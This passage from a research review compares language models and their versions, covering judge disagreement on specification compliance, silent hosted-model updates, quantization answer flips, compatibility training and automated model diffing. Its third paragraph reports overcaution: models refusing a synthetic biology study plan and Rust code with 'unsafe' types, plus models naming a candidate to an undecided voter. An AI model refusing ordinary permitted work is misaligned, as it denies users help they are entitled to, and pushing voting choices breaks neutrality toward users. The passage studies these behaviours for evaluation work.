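Models can also interpret the same rule differently. The specification requires an objective point of view, but when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. The judging models similarly disagreed about a response that, at the user's request, outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge found the response compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude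 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the rule on factual accuracy.

Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance given how often each flagged responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges and corrects for chance, was only 0.42. Some of the failures in the table may therefore reflect how the judges interpreted the specification.

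Some disagreements pointed to faults in a model. Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a plan for studying synthetic biology because a safety filter blocked the request. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller models complied. When an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each named a candidate.

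Comparing models cannot find a breach of their specification that they all commit in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the rule that models should present any perspective, though the specification also calls for factual accuracy.

### Silent updates of hosted models

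Many developers use language models that run on another company's servers, and the company may update a model without telling them. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied such updates in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, using five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update and tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments.

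Overall, 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong. An update's effect depended on the prompt. One update, which silently replaced the model but kept its name, lowered the accuracy of a simple prompt on a set of online comments from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. Developers who test an update with only one prompt may therefore misjudge its effect on another.

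Random variation does not explain most of these regressions. In 63.8% of them, 20 repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 had all given the same answer. The regressions were also concentrated in certain kinds of input. In a collection of GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend running regression tests on groups of similar inputs, because overall accuracy can hide such losses and individual answers change too often.

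More recent work shows that a hosted model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 comparison by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which the choice of serving software alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A developer who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell whether the serving software or the model has changed.

### Answers that flip under quantization

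Quantization can also change many of a language model's answers without much effect on its accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy changed by at most 2% across six quantization methods and seven tasks, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, because different models rarely produce exactly the same text on tasks without fixed options.

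Quantization corrects almost as many answers as it spoils because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. The probabilities of their top two options are then closer, so a small disturbance can more easily reverse them. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If it had started with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, it would have changed 30 of the right ones and 53 of the wrong ones. Each question has only one right option, so a changed wrong answer could still be wrong. If slightly more than a third of the 53 became right, about 20 answers would be corrected, and accuracy would fall by only one percentage point even though 50 answers had changed between right and wrong.

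In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) measured "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. If both models have accuracy α, this share can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to α. For example, two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. The negative flip rate is α minus the correctness agreement, so in this example it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

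Blagojevich and Sunderland tested Clef on 31,275 questions and found that quantizing it to 4 bits in the Q4_K_M format reduced the number of correct answers by only six, although 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, a quantized model's distance from the original doesn't show which model's response is correct. Such distances can help a developer preserve the original's behaviour, but they don't measure quality.

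### Training for compatible updates

Echterhoff and colleagues developed MUSCLE, a method meant to prevent negative flips when developers replace a large base model. Many developers adapt such a model to their own task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the base model changes, they have to retrain the adapter.

MUSCLE starts from the adapter trained for the new model and trains it further. For each token, training keeps the adapted model close to the new model if the adapted model already predicts that token correctly, and otherwise pulls it towards the old model. After training, only the updated model has to run.

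In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this lowered the negative flip rate by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, which left fewer errors that could be negative flips. As a share of the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent, the negative flip rate fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%, so higher accuracy accounts for much of the improvement.

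MUSCLE helped little when the old model was much weaker than the new one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, two small models from Microsoft, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 3.4% to 30.0% with ordinary training but only to 27.0% with MUSCLE. In 2025, Ricci and colleagues also found that, for image classifiers, the method with the fewest negative flips did not have the lowest overall error rate.

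### Finding behavioural differences automatically

Compatibility training uses examples from a known task, but an update can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method for finding such changes between a model and an altered version of it:

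1. Group prompts by topic and collect responses from both models.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of responses and have it propose a difference as a hypothesis in plain language.
3. Show a judging model new responses from the same group without revealing which model wrote them, and have it score how well each fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Keep the hypothesis if a statistical test shows that the scores distinguish the two models.

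Testing many hypotheses will confirm some false ones by chance, so Pope and colleagues adjusted the test to keep the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted at 5% or less. To check that the method could find real differences, they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the search four times for each. Every run produced at least one accepted hypothesis that described the persona.

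They then compared three models with versions that they or other developers had altered. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses across three runs, with the number proposed in brackets.

| Alteration | Prompts about personality and values | Prompts about people and groups | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 (135) | 25.3 (50) | 12.7 (15) |
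| Editing ten facts | 41 (135) | 37.3 (50) | 12.7 (15) |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 (135) | 10.0 (50) | 0.67 (15) |

Editing ten facts had unexpected side effects. The edited model often drifted into topics such as Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits were about places like Tirana, Albania's capital. Standard yes-or-no personality tests had shown almost no change.

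None of the 135 hypotheses in the Harry Potter comparison was accepted, which suggests that the method does not routinely report differences that don't exist. But the two models were not identical, so the result does not directly measure the false positive rate. A stricter check would compare two sets of responses from the same model, where any accepted hypothesis would be false. An accepted hypothesis can also be partly wrong, because one accurate detail may be enough for the judging model to tell the responses apart.

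Comparing the models' internal features instead of their responses also produces false positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that further training can change how a model represents a feature, so a feature that seems to exist in only one model may exist in both.

The search by Pope and colleagues examines typical responses, so it can miss rare failures, and its results depend on the prompts. Because it requires only responses, a similar search is possible for commercial models whose weights are secret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) recommends methods of this kind for checking new releases, but it evaluates only the differences these methods report, so it cannot determine how many they miss.
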